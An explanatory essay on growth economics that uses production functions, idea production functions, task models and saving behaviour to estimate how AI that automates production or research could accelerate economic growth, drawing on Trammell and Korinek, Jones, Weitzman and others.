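# Self-improving capital: how AI that does research could speed economic growth

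## What does it mean for capital to improve itself?

In economics, capital means the things people have made in order to produce other things, such as factories, trucks, tools and computers. When capital wears out, its owners usually replace it with something better, because scientists and engineers have found better designs in the meantime. Until now, people have done this research. If artificial intelligence (AI) can do research, then part of an economy's capital helps to develop the technology that makes later capital more productive, and in that sense capital improves itself. Economists can use growth theory, which explains why output rises over decades and centuries, to work out how much faster an economy could grow as a result.

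The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Economists took up the idea much later. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the models they had built by then, and separates those in which AI helps make goods from those in which it helps make discoveries.

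Any such model has to start from the fact that gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years (Jones, 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Electricity, the car and the computer all arrived in that time, but none of them permanently changed the rate. Growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, however, so the rate isn't fixed. What would it take to change it again?

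### Output, capital and technology

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output for each combination of inputs. In a common version, output Y depends on capital K, labor L and the technology level A, which stands for the stock of useful ideas:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponents on capital and labor add up to one, so an economy with twice as many machines and workers produces twice as much. The exponent α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. If firms compete and pay each input what its last unit adds to output, α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. This share has long been about one third in rich countries. Workers receive the rest, the labor share.

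Capital comes out of output. People consume most of what the economy produces, and what they save becomes new machines and buildings. If they save a fraction s of output each year, and a fraction d of the existing capital wears out, then

capital next year = K + s × Y − d × K

More capital yields more output, which allows more saving and so more capital, but this loop can't run forever because the exponent α is less than one. With α at one third, doubling the machines while the workforce and the technology stay the same raises output by only 26 percent, and it doubles the wear. A typist with ten keyboards types little more than a typist with one. As capital grows, a larger share of saving goes to replacing old machines, until all saving is used this way and output stops rising.

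Better technology restarts the process, and saving then magnifies the gain. If A rises by 1 percent, output immediately rises by 1 percent. In time, savers turn part of the extra output into 1 percent more capital, which raises output by another third of a percent. That leads to a further third of a percent of capital, and so on. The increases in output, 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, add up to 1.5 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, state the general rule that, in the long run, output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α).

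American history fits this account. US capital has grown greatly since 1950, but only in step with output, because technology kept making more machines worth having. When Jones splits the 2 percent growth rate into its sources, changes in the ratio of capital to output contribute roughly nothing.

### Why an idea differs from a machine

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the fact that technological designs are non-rival. Most goods are rival, which means that when one person or firm uses them, nobody else can. But once someone has paid to create a design, anyone with access to it can use it repeatedly, in any number of places, at no additional cost.

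Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubles the engineering time, and the extra hours yield a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can make, it has doubled every input and ships three times as much storage. Doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, and a better design raises it further. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

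Jones illustrates the same point with an office. Giving a million workers a computer each means building a million computers, but a spreadsheet program only has to be written once for all of them to use it. Because one good idea raises the productivity of everybody who can use it, income per person depends on the *total* stock of ideas but on the amount of capital *per person*.

### From research effort to growth

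In Romer's model the growth rate rises with the amount of skilled labor an economy has. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this kind of prediction. Research workforces had swelled for decades, and growth had not sped up. Jones kept Romer's machinery and changed one part, so that discoveries can get harder as technology advances. The centre of the revised theory is the idea production function, which links the growth rate of technology to research effort R and to the technology already reached:

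growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers at the same time speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they are only 41 percent faster, because laboratories duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how strongly ideas get harder to find as technology, A, improves. At β = 1, once A has doubled, the same team improves it at half the former percentage rate. At β = 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever.

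When β is above zero, steady growth requires a balance. As technology advances, the term A^(−β) shrinks by β times the growth rate of A. As the research workforce expands, the term R^λ grows by λ times the growth rate of R. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the two movements cancel:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The share of people who do research cannot rise beyond 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Technology therefore grows at the rate of population growth times λ/β, which is Jones's result. Economists have measured λ/β at roughly one third for the US economy as a whole, so if the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.33 percent a year. Economists call theories of this type semi-endogenous growth models because research produces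 the growth, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model doesn't explain.

The ratio λ/β, the return to research r, also determines how much a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of technology. Suppose a country doubles its number of researchers and keeps them. Technology grows faster at first, but as it advances, new ideas become harder to find, and growth drifts back to its old rate. The level of technology remains higher than it would have been, by 26 percent if r is one third. How long the faster growth lasts depends on β. Jones calculates that a growth rate of 2 percent takes 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, and about 200 years if β is 0.2.

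That is also how Jones reconciles a long-run rate of 0.33 percent with the 2 percent growth Americans have had. Since 1950, in this accounting, rising education has added about 0.5 percentage points a year and the growing share of people in work another 0.2. A better match of people to jobs, as barriers against women and Black Americans fell, has added 0.3, and the growing share of the workforce in research 0.7. Population growth accounts for the remaining 0.3. The figures for research and population are rough, because Jones assumed a return of one third and worked backward from it. Whatever the exact split, most of these increases must end, because nobody can spend an entire life in school and no country can put more than all of its workers into laboratories. Growth then slows toward the rate that population growth can support, unless a new source of research effort, such as machines that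 do research, takes over.

### How well machines can stand in for people

How much machines add in a factory or laboratory depends on how well they can replace people as machines become plentiful and people do not. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, and buyers then use 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is two. Inputs with an elasticity above one are called gross substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for scarcity of the other. Inputs with an elasticity below one are called gross complements, and the scarce one limits output.

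An early version of the survey, which Trammell and Korinek wrote for readers outside economics, explains the elasticity of substitution with everyday examples. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes can't make up for a missing right one. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are close substitutes, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods when industry made them abundant.

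Between the two cases lies an elasticity of exactly one, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Here each input keeps the same share of income however plentiful it becomes. The production function with the fixed exponents α and 1 − α is of this kind. A more general formula covers all the cases:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a lies between zero and one. The parameter ρ (rho) equals (elasticity − 1) / elasticity, so ρ is negative for gross complements and positive for gross substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas formula.

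The effect of adding capital depends heavily on ρ. Suppose one unit of capital and one unit of labor, weighted equally, produce one unit of output. If capital then grows a thousandfold while labor stays fixed, output rises to just under 2 with an elasticity of one half, about 32 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and 266 with an elasticity of two. In the first case, no further amount of capital can raise output above 2. Doubling capital once more raises output by 0.05 percent, 41 percent and 96 percent, respectively. Of the three, only the economy with an elasticity of two keeps getting nearly proportional gains from more capital, so only there can accumulation sustain growth by itself.

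In today's economies, the elasticity between capital and labor is no more than one, according to a review of the measurements cited in Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision of their survey. Aghion and colleagues compare production under gross complements to a chain with a weak link, because the tasks that only people can do hold down total output, however cheap the automated ones become. The economic case that AI could differ from earlier machines is largely that it could raise this elasticity above one. It might do so in research but not in factories, or the reverse.

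### Three shapes of growth

Growth theorists call growth exponential when its rate is constant, whether fast or slow, although people often use the word for any fast growth. In two other kinds of growth, the growth rate itself rises. In double-exponential growth, it rises by a constant percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the level already reached, so fast that the equations give an infinite value at a finite date. All three start in the table at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent a year, compounded continuously. The growth rate then rises by 2 percent of itself each year in the double-exponential column and in proportion to the level in the hyperbolic column.

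| Year | Exponential: level (growth rate) | Double-exponential: level (growth rate) | Hyperbolic: level (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| 20 | 1.5 (2%) | 1.6 (3.0%) | 1.7 (3.3%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5.0 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.6 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 595 (15%) | – |

For the first twenty years an observer could hardly tell the columns apart, especially given the noise in real statistics. The hyperbolic path then pulls ahead because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

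Nothing physical becomes infinite, so Trammell and Korinek treat such a path as one that an economy might follow for some time, until land, energy or some other limit takes hold. Something like it may already have happened once. In the 2025 revision, they point to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, which explains why the human population grew at an accelerating and arguably hyperbolic pace over the million years before modern industry. More people found more ideas, better ideas yielded more food, and more food supported more people. This loop depended on population rising in line with output. That link has broken in rich countries, where extra output now raises incomes and no longer leads to larger families. Machines could restore the loop, since people can build more of them whenever there is output to spare.

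### Machines that copy and machines that discover

Trammell and Korinek write that AI might let capital "self-replicate", by taking over the production of goods, or "self-improve", by taking over the production of knowledge.

Self-replicating capital consists of machines that can do the work needed to produce more machines, such as mining, smelting, assembly and transport. Their owners invest part of each year's output in more machines, and a lack of workers doesn't slow them down. Output then grows exponentially even if the machines' design never improves, because their number keeps growing.

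Self-improving capital consists of machines that do research. In the idea production function, capital takes the place of the human researchers:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × K^λ

Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital does more research, which improves technology again. The results of this research are non-rival. While an extra robot adds only its own output, a better design can improve every robot built from then on, and better software can improve those already at work. Trammell and Korinek note that an AI model answers a query with a packet of information, not a "widget", which makes research a natural use for such systems.

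Discovery also differs from copying because it gets harder as technology advances, by an amount that β measures. A robot can build its thousandth duplicate as easily as its first, as long as materials and energy hold out. The outcome of the research loop therefore depends on whether extra capital adds to discovery faster than advancing technology makes discovery harder.

Either ability could arrive without the other. AI systems might design chips, drugs and engines while people still run the factories and build the houses. Inventive effort would then be plentiful, but output would still depend on how many people were available to make things. Or robots might do all the physical work of an economy and invent nothing. If both abilities arrive, they reinforce each other. In an illustration by Trammell and Korinek, robots that also become more productive double their numbers in the first year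 and triple them in the second.

A forecast in which AI does every kind of work will show very fast growth, but not how much of it comes from the research loop. Trammell and Korinek's summary of the literature changed on this point. In 2023 they wrote that self-replication typically speeds up growth and lowers the labor share, that self-improvement speeds up growth further, and that sufficiently advanced AI "is likely to deliver both effects", meaning faster growth and a lower labor share. In the 2025 revision, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, they treat the two kinds of automation separately. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research would accelerate the transformation but "may not produce it in isolation".

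These statements do not conflict, because the earlier one concerns AI that can do everything and the later one concerns what each ability would achieve alone. The change did not come mainly from new data, since the best-known estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find already appears in the 2023 version. But it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who expects machine researchers to transform growth while people still make the goods. They have to show that the return to research is high enough.

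Trammell and Korinek think automated research is more likely than replication to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to set off growth more explosive than replication alone could bring. They add that research may not be the only thing automated for long, because machines that can do everything people do in production are possible in principle, and automated researchers could work on how to build them.

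## How fast could growth become if AI only produced goods and services?

Estimating what machine researchers would add to growth requires knowing how fast an economy could grow without them. Suppose AI and robots take over the production of goods and services while people keep doing research at the usual pace. The resulting change in growth is the output-side effect of AI. In most models, this effect is very large only if machines take over all of this work, and even then growth may take decades to build up.

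### Machines that need no workers

If a machine can do everything a worker can, extra machines stay useful without extra people, and the output of machines and workers simply adds up:

Y = A × K + B × L

B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is what one machine produces. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. As the machines multiply, the workers' part becomes a negligible share of the total, which leaves

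Y = A × K

Economists call this the AK model. The exponent on capital has risen from about one third to one, so doubling the machines always doubles output.

If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out, the economy gains s × A × K machines a year and loses d × K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth rate of K = s × A − d

If A is constant, output grows exponentially at this rate even without new inventions. How fast that is depends on A. Suppose people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces a third of its own value each year, roughly what capital yields today with workers' help, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year. If it produces its full value, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate radically unless the machines replicate slowly.

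Human researchers would keep improving the machines. If A rises by a constant percentage each year, so does s × A, and growth becomes double-exponential. The focus of research would probably change too. Today the most valuable research tends to make workers more productive, because they are the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines can replace workers, it typically makes sense to improve only the machines. But since people still set the pace of research, extra output doesn't speed it up, and output in the model never becomes infinite at a finite date.

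Machines might also become able to build other machines before they can teach children or look after the sick. In that case capital could still multiply quickly, but consumers would benefit less. If machines and people produce consumer goods according to a Cobb-Douglas function with a capital share of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If the two are instead gross complements, the supply of human labor limits consumption.

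### What land does to the growth rate

Production also needs land, minerals and energy, and nobody can multiply those at will. To include them, Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor W, which they call land for short:

Y = A × K^α × W^(1−α)

Machines now do all the work, so α is the share of income that goes to their owners, and landowners receive the rest. The exponent on capital is again below one, and accumulation alone cannot sustain growth. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, while land doesn't grow at all. Therefore

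growth rate of Y = growth rate of A + α × growth rate of Y

growth rate of Y = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

The same rule holds in an ordinary economy, but with a much smaller α. If technology grows by 1 percent a year and capital receives 33 percent of income, output grows by about 1.5 percent a year. With the same technology growth, if machines receive 95 percent of income and land receives the other 5 percent, output grows by 1 / 0.05 = 20 percent a year. If land's share were 10 percent, output would grow only half as fast.

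The economy also approaches 20 percent growth slowly. The table shows annual output growth under the earlier assumptions about saving and wear, for machines that at first yield a third of their value each year. Technology improves by 1 percent a year except in the third column.

| Years after the switch | People still do the work | Machines do it, constant technology | Machines do it, improving technology | Machines do it, improving technology and land |
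|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 57.6% | 16.7% |
| Long run | 1.5% | 3.3% | no limit | 20% |

When land is included as an input to production, growth takes about eighty years to pass 10 percent. If the first such machines produced output equal to their own value each year, growth would start at 20 percent. For people alive when these machines come into use, the machines' productivity would matter much more than the scarcity of land.

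Delays like these are one reason to distinguish AI's capabilities from its effect on GDP. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and find 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

Land could also matter more than the formula allows. If machines and natural resources are gross complements, the scarce resource eventually stops growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how an economy can stagnate in this way. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and that share isn't rising appreciably. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. In this scenario, land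 rules out endless acceleration only because research runs at a fixed pace, and machine researchers could change that pace.

### When people still do some of the work

Economists use task models to study what happens when machines can do most, but not all, of the jobs in production. In these models, output requires many different tasks, and automation means that machines take over some of them.

Aghion and colleagues start from a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, and the capital share α equals the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. If technology grows by 1 percent a year, a rise in α from one third to two thirds would double economic growth from 1.5 to 3 percent a year. But machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so under this model both the growth rate and the capital share should have kept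 rising, and neither did for most of the twentieth century.

A better fit comes from treating tasks as gross complements. Let f be the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do, and let one machine do as much as one worker on those tasks. With an elasticity of one half between tasks, and enough machines to cover the automated ones, output is

Y = 1 / [f² / K + (1 − f)² / L]

However many machines there are, output can't exceed L / (1 − f)², where L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. This ceiling is 4 units per worker when machines do half of the tasks and 16 when they do three quarters. It doubles once because each remaining task has twice as many workers, and again because half as many tasks limit output. If AI raised the share from half to three quarters over twenty years, and people built machines fast enough to keep up, automation could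 raise output by about 7 percent a year over that period, after which growth from this source would end.

Automation sustains growth only if it continues. If machines take over 1 percent of the *remaining* human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year, which is also the historical growth rate of US income per person. When Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of tasks in each period, growth also resembles that of the past century. On this view, AI could automate a great many tasks and only keep growth at its past rate.

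When all tasks are automated (f = 1), the labor term drops out of the equation, the ceiling disappears, and the economy follows the AK model. Automating the last few percent of tasks can therefore matter more for long-run growth than automating all the earlier ones. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the tasks not yet automated act as weak links that restrain explosive growth.

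Korinek and Suh identify an exception in which partial automation produces a burst of very fast growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 machines, and AI suddenly makes 90 percent of tasks automatable. There are too few machines to do all of those tasks, so people still do some of them. Each new machine frees a person for the work that only people can do, and output rises as it would in the AK model. This lasts until there are 900 machines, when all 100 workers are doing the tasks that only people can do and labor is again the scarce input.

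In their simulations, if AI takes over every task within five or twenty years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual case, especially on the five-year schedule. If AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, labor temporarily stops being scarce.

It is hard to judge how far today's economy is from full automation. Trammell and Korinek warn against counting the tasks on current lists of occupations, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. They also expect these new tasks to stop mattering at some point, since people have a finite set of abilities and a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too. Even then, Korinek and Suh note, a society might choose to keep human judges and priests.

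But full automation may not have to wait for better machines. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs twenty times as much as a worker. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the robot's price stays the same, the two will cost the same after about 150 years, and firms will start to buy robots. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rising wages will eventually make such machines profitable, as long as somebody can build them at some price. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura similarly find in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model* that growth can last without technological progress if producers smoothly adopt automation as capital accumulates.

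*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which production leads to hyperbolic growth. The range of tasks that machines can do widens as the economy accumulates data and capital. Either of these on its own yields only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other and growth becomes explosive. The result holds even if capital and labor are gross complements at every given level of automation. It is debatable whether this counts as an output-side effect, since the growing stock of data improves what machines can do, much as research would.

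### Will people save enough?

All these growth rates depend on the table's assumption that people always save a quarter of output. If they spent their new wealth instead, growth could stay slow.

Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating when A keeps rising. A person who can invest at a high interest rate has a reason to consume less now and more later. Standard theory puts this as follows:

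growth rate of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they grow richer. If impatience is 2 percent and η is 2, people choose consumption growth of 4 percent a year at an interest rate of 10 percent, and 19 percent a year at an interest rate of 40 percent. Because the interest rate follows the yield of the machines, it rises exponentially with A, and so does the consumption growth people want. That growth requires output to accelerate too, so people keep investing enough to make it accelerate. The argument fails if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer, because they would then be so satisfied that hardly any return could persuade them to postpone consumption.

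The argument also depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite models in which impatient retirees hold most of the capital and saving may respond quite differently. But they also point to evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller fraction of their income than those who live mainly on capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) builds a model on this difference. If people save 10 percent of wages and 50 percent of capital income, an economy with a capital share of one third saves 23 percent of its income. If the capital share rises to 95 percent and those two saving rates stay the same, the economy saves 48 percent.

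*Saving for the Machines* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) studies the same problem, and its simulations suggest that growth could depend heavily on how saving responds to automation. In one simulation, EconoTimes reports in *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, growth reaches 11.7 percent a year if households choose their saving optimally. With the same path of technology, growth reaches only 2.2 percent if saving stays at 23 percent, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. Saving rises in the model mainly because automation shifts income toward capital.

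The AK formula illustrates how saving can open such a gap. If machines yield a third of their value each year and 5 percent of them wear out, saving 23 percent of output leads to growth of 2.7 percent, while saving 50 percent leads to 11.7 percent. More than doubling the saving rate can therefore more than quadruple growth, though the close match with Fernández-Villaverde's figures is a coincidence. The two results about saving are compatible, because Trammell and Korinek show that growth eventually accelerates under standard preferences, while the simulation shows how slow it could be in the meantime if saving did not rise.

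In the same simulation, the ten-year real interest rate jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when the automation shock arrives. The ten-year real yield on US Treasury bonds was 2.77 percent on October 20, 2026, which suggests investors did not yet expect such a boom.

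## Can AI speed discovery while people still do the research?

AI can also raise growth by helping the people who do research. A chemist can ask a model which of a million molecules to test first, and an engineer can have it write the code for a simulation. Both still choose the problems and judge the results. The effect on growth depends largely on whether the help improves once or keeps improving.

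The economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued in 2019 that AI could matter more in research than on the factory floor. According to Trammell and Korinek, the three expected more from deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, than from robots. This was because deep learning can contribute to discovery. They saw it as a new method of invention, an idea they took from Zvi Griliches's 1957 work on hybrid corn. Once breeders knew how to cross inbred lines, they could develop a new variety for each region, so the technique was worth more than any one variety.

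Microscopes and computers also helped people invent things, yet growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year. The idea production function is one way to explain this.

### One improvement or many

Suppose a new tool multiplies the pace of discovery by a factor m, with the same researchers and the same technology to start from:

growth rate of A = m × θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

If m is 2, technology at first grows twice as fast. As after a one-time increase in the number of researchers, growth then drifts back to its old rate, which it reaches once the higher level of technology has cancelled the tool's contribution:

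(A with the tool / A without it)^β = m

A with the tool / A without it = m^(1/β)

The best-known estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1, which Trammell and Korinek take from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, doubling the pace of discovery raises the level of technology by 25 percent in the long run, since 2^(1/3.1) is 1.25. Increasing the pace tenfold would only slightly more than double the level of technology. If β were 1, doubling the pace would be enough to double it.

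The gain is even smaller if the tool lets each researcher do the work of two, because m is then only 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, technology ends up 12 percent higher.

Growth stays higher only while the tool itself keeps improving. The balance that steady growth requires then has one more term:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R + growth rate of m

The growth rate of technology therefore rises by the rate at which the tool increases researchers' productivity, divided by β. With β at 3.1, a tool that makes researchers 3.1 percent more productive every year adds one percentage point to technology growth. To add ten points, it would have to make them 31 percent more productive every year.

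The table compares a single doubling with steady improvement, assuming technology would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year. The figures in brackets show how much higher the level of technology is than it would have been without the tool.

| Years after the tool arrives | Productivity doubles once: growth of technology (gain in level) | Productivity rises 3.1% a year: growth of technology (gain in level) |
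|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% (0%) | 1.0% (0%) |
| 10 | 1.6% (8%) | 1.3% (2%) |
| 25 | 1.3% (15%) | 1.6% (9%) |
| 50 | 1.1% (21%) | 1.9% (34%) |
| 100 | 1.0% (24%) | 2.0% (118%) |
| Long run | 1.0% (25%) | 2.0% (no limit) |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart for some time, because researchers don't all adopt a tool at once. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes a model in which better AI raises scientific productivity by more when a larger share of scientists are expert in using it. Productivity could therefore keep rising for years after a tool stops improving, because more scientists learn to use it.

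The same paper allows for a more optimistic result because it uses Romer's original formula, in which β is zero and the number of new ideas per year is research productivity × A × R. A single doubling of productivity then doubles growth forever. Agrawal and colleagues would regard a rise from 2 to 4 percent a year as transformational. But Jones objected to Romer's formula because, if β were zero, the expansion of research over the past century should also have raised growth. The paper is more convincing on what determines m. It treats research productivity as the product of four terms, for how well scientists find questions, generate ideas, design solutions and test them.

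Of the four steps, AI has helped most with design, according to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026). In drug discovery, software can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. A large gain in one step can therefore leave m close to one.

### Searching among combinations

So far m has been an assumed number. Models of recombinant growth, in which new ideas are combinations of old ones, describe how a research tool might change m. They also allow for much larger effects.

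Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. If researchers combine ideas two at a time, then

number of possible pairs = A × (A − 1) / 2

A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. Suppose one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, which researchers can combine with all the others. If they test every new pair, the stock grows to about 2,000 ideas in five rounds, with most of the increase in the last round. If they can test only 5,000 pairs per round, they add 50 ideas each time and have 350 after five rounds. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing them into usable form.

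AI could relax this limit by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built this possibility into a growth model. Each researcher has access to only A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ (phi) lies between zero and one. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can draw on 100 ideas out of 10,000. Researchers may combine any number of these ideas at once, so the number of possible combinations is

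Z = 2^(A^φ)

Ten ideas allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Most are worthless or already known. The number of discoveries is

discoveries per researcher = c × (Z^κ − 1) / κ

Here c is a general measure of research productivity. κ (kappa) measures how well researchers cope with a larger search. When Z is large, 1 percent more combinations lead to κ percent more discoveries. As κ approaches zero, discoveries per researcher approach c × ln 2 × A^φ. Multiplying by R^λ to account for all researchers, and dividing by A, gives the growth rate:

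growth rate of A = c × ln 2 × A^(φ−1) × R^λ

This is the idea production function again, with β = 1 − φ. AI could raise c, φ or κ, and the results would be very different depending on which it raised.

Raising c produces the one-time gain described earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models one source of this gain, a tool that ranks candidates so that a laboratory can test the most promising first. If one molecule in a thousand works and the laboratory tests them in random order, it needs about 500 tests on average. If the tool reliably places the right molecule at a random position in the top hundred, the laboratory needs about 50. Testing becomes ten times as productive, but growth stays higher only if later tools keep improving the ranking.

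A higher φ means researchers can find and use more of what others already know. This lowers β and so raises growth permanently. If λ is 1 and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, technology grows 2.5 times as fast as the research workforce instead of twice as fast. Trammell and Korinek note that online libraries and search engines may already have raised φ. If so, either the gain was small or something else outweighed it, because US productivity growth fell from 1.03 percent a year in 1994–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2004–2014, according to figures by the economist Robert Gordon that Agrawal and colleagues quote.

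κ has the largest effect. If it stays even slightly above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without limit, and Trammell and Korinek show that growth becomes hyperbolic. They infer that κ must be about zero at present, since this hasn't happened. But a small positive value could go unnoticed for a long time. With φ at 0.5, κ at 0.01 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls by 86 percent as the stock of ideas rises from 100 to 10,000, so ideas seem to be getting harder to find. But the growth rate then rises, and at a stock of a million it is ten times as high as it was at 10,000.

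Agrawal and colleagues rule out this outcome by assumption. In their model, a new AI tool raises κ for a while, but as ideas accumulate, the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any tool and κ returns to zero. Growth is faster in the meantime, but the long-run rate is unchanged. They make this assumption to avoid unbounded growth, which they say would break any reasonable growth model. The choice is sensible, but it can't show how long an AI tool would keep up with the growing search.

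Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives a better reason to expect κ to be near zero. He treats the value of each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which very good results are extremely rare. In an exponential distribution, for example, the best of a million draws is on average about 14 times the mean, and the best of a trillion is about 28 times the mean, so a million times as many combinations only doubles the value of the best one. As the number of ideas grows, the number of combinations explodes, but the value of the best one grows at an ordinary pace, and even a perfect search tool could not find anything better.

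These models also may not fit the data. Trammell and Korinek point out that the measured β of 3.1 would require φ to be −2.1, which would mean that researchers make fewer discoveries as the stock of ideas grows. The search model works only if φ is positive. The economist Songyuan Teng notes that there is little empirical evidence on combinatorial growth.

One finding suggests AI could even narrow the search for new ideas. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million natural science papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations. But they studied a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics, and their papers led to 22 percent less follow-on engagement among researchers. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the extra output, since more productive scientists may also have been quicker to adopt it.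 Still, if new ideas come from combining different old ones, a field can miss some when its members crowd into the same topics, even as each publishes more.

### When research uses more computers

AI may also make research more dependent on capital. This can raise growth permanently even if people remain necessary, because the supply of computers grows along with output, while population growth limits the supply of researchers. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure this effect. They split research effort into capital K, mainly computing power, and the labor of scientists L:

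growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × K^u × L^v

The exponents u and v give the percentage by which discovery speeds up when researchers have 1 percent more capital or when there is 1 percent more scientific labor. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which in their model is the growth rate of A plus population growth. Steady growth therefore requires

β × growth rate of A = u × (growth rate of A + population growth) + v × population growth

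growth rate of A = population growth × (u + v) / (β − u)

A higher u raises the numerator because research has more inputs that grow. It also lowers the denominator because better technology leads to more research equipment.

To estimate u and v, Besiroglu and colleagues collected data on 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 that either classified images or located objects in them. For each model, they estimated the computing power used in training and how far it improved on earlier models. To measure the scientists' ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. Among models from the same year, 1 percent more computing power went with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more scientific ability went with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress.

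From these and similar estimates, they calculated that a profitable laboratory doing this kind of research would spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. In most fields of US science and engineering, capital accounts for less than 20 percent of research spending. They concluded that if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, US productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, 1.7 to 2 times the average since 1948.

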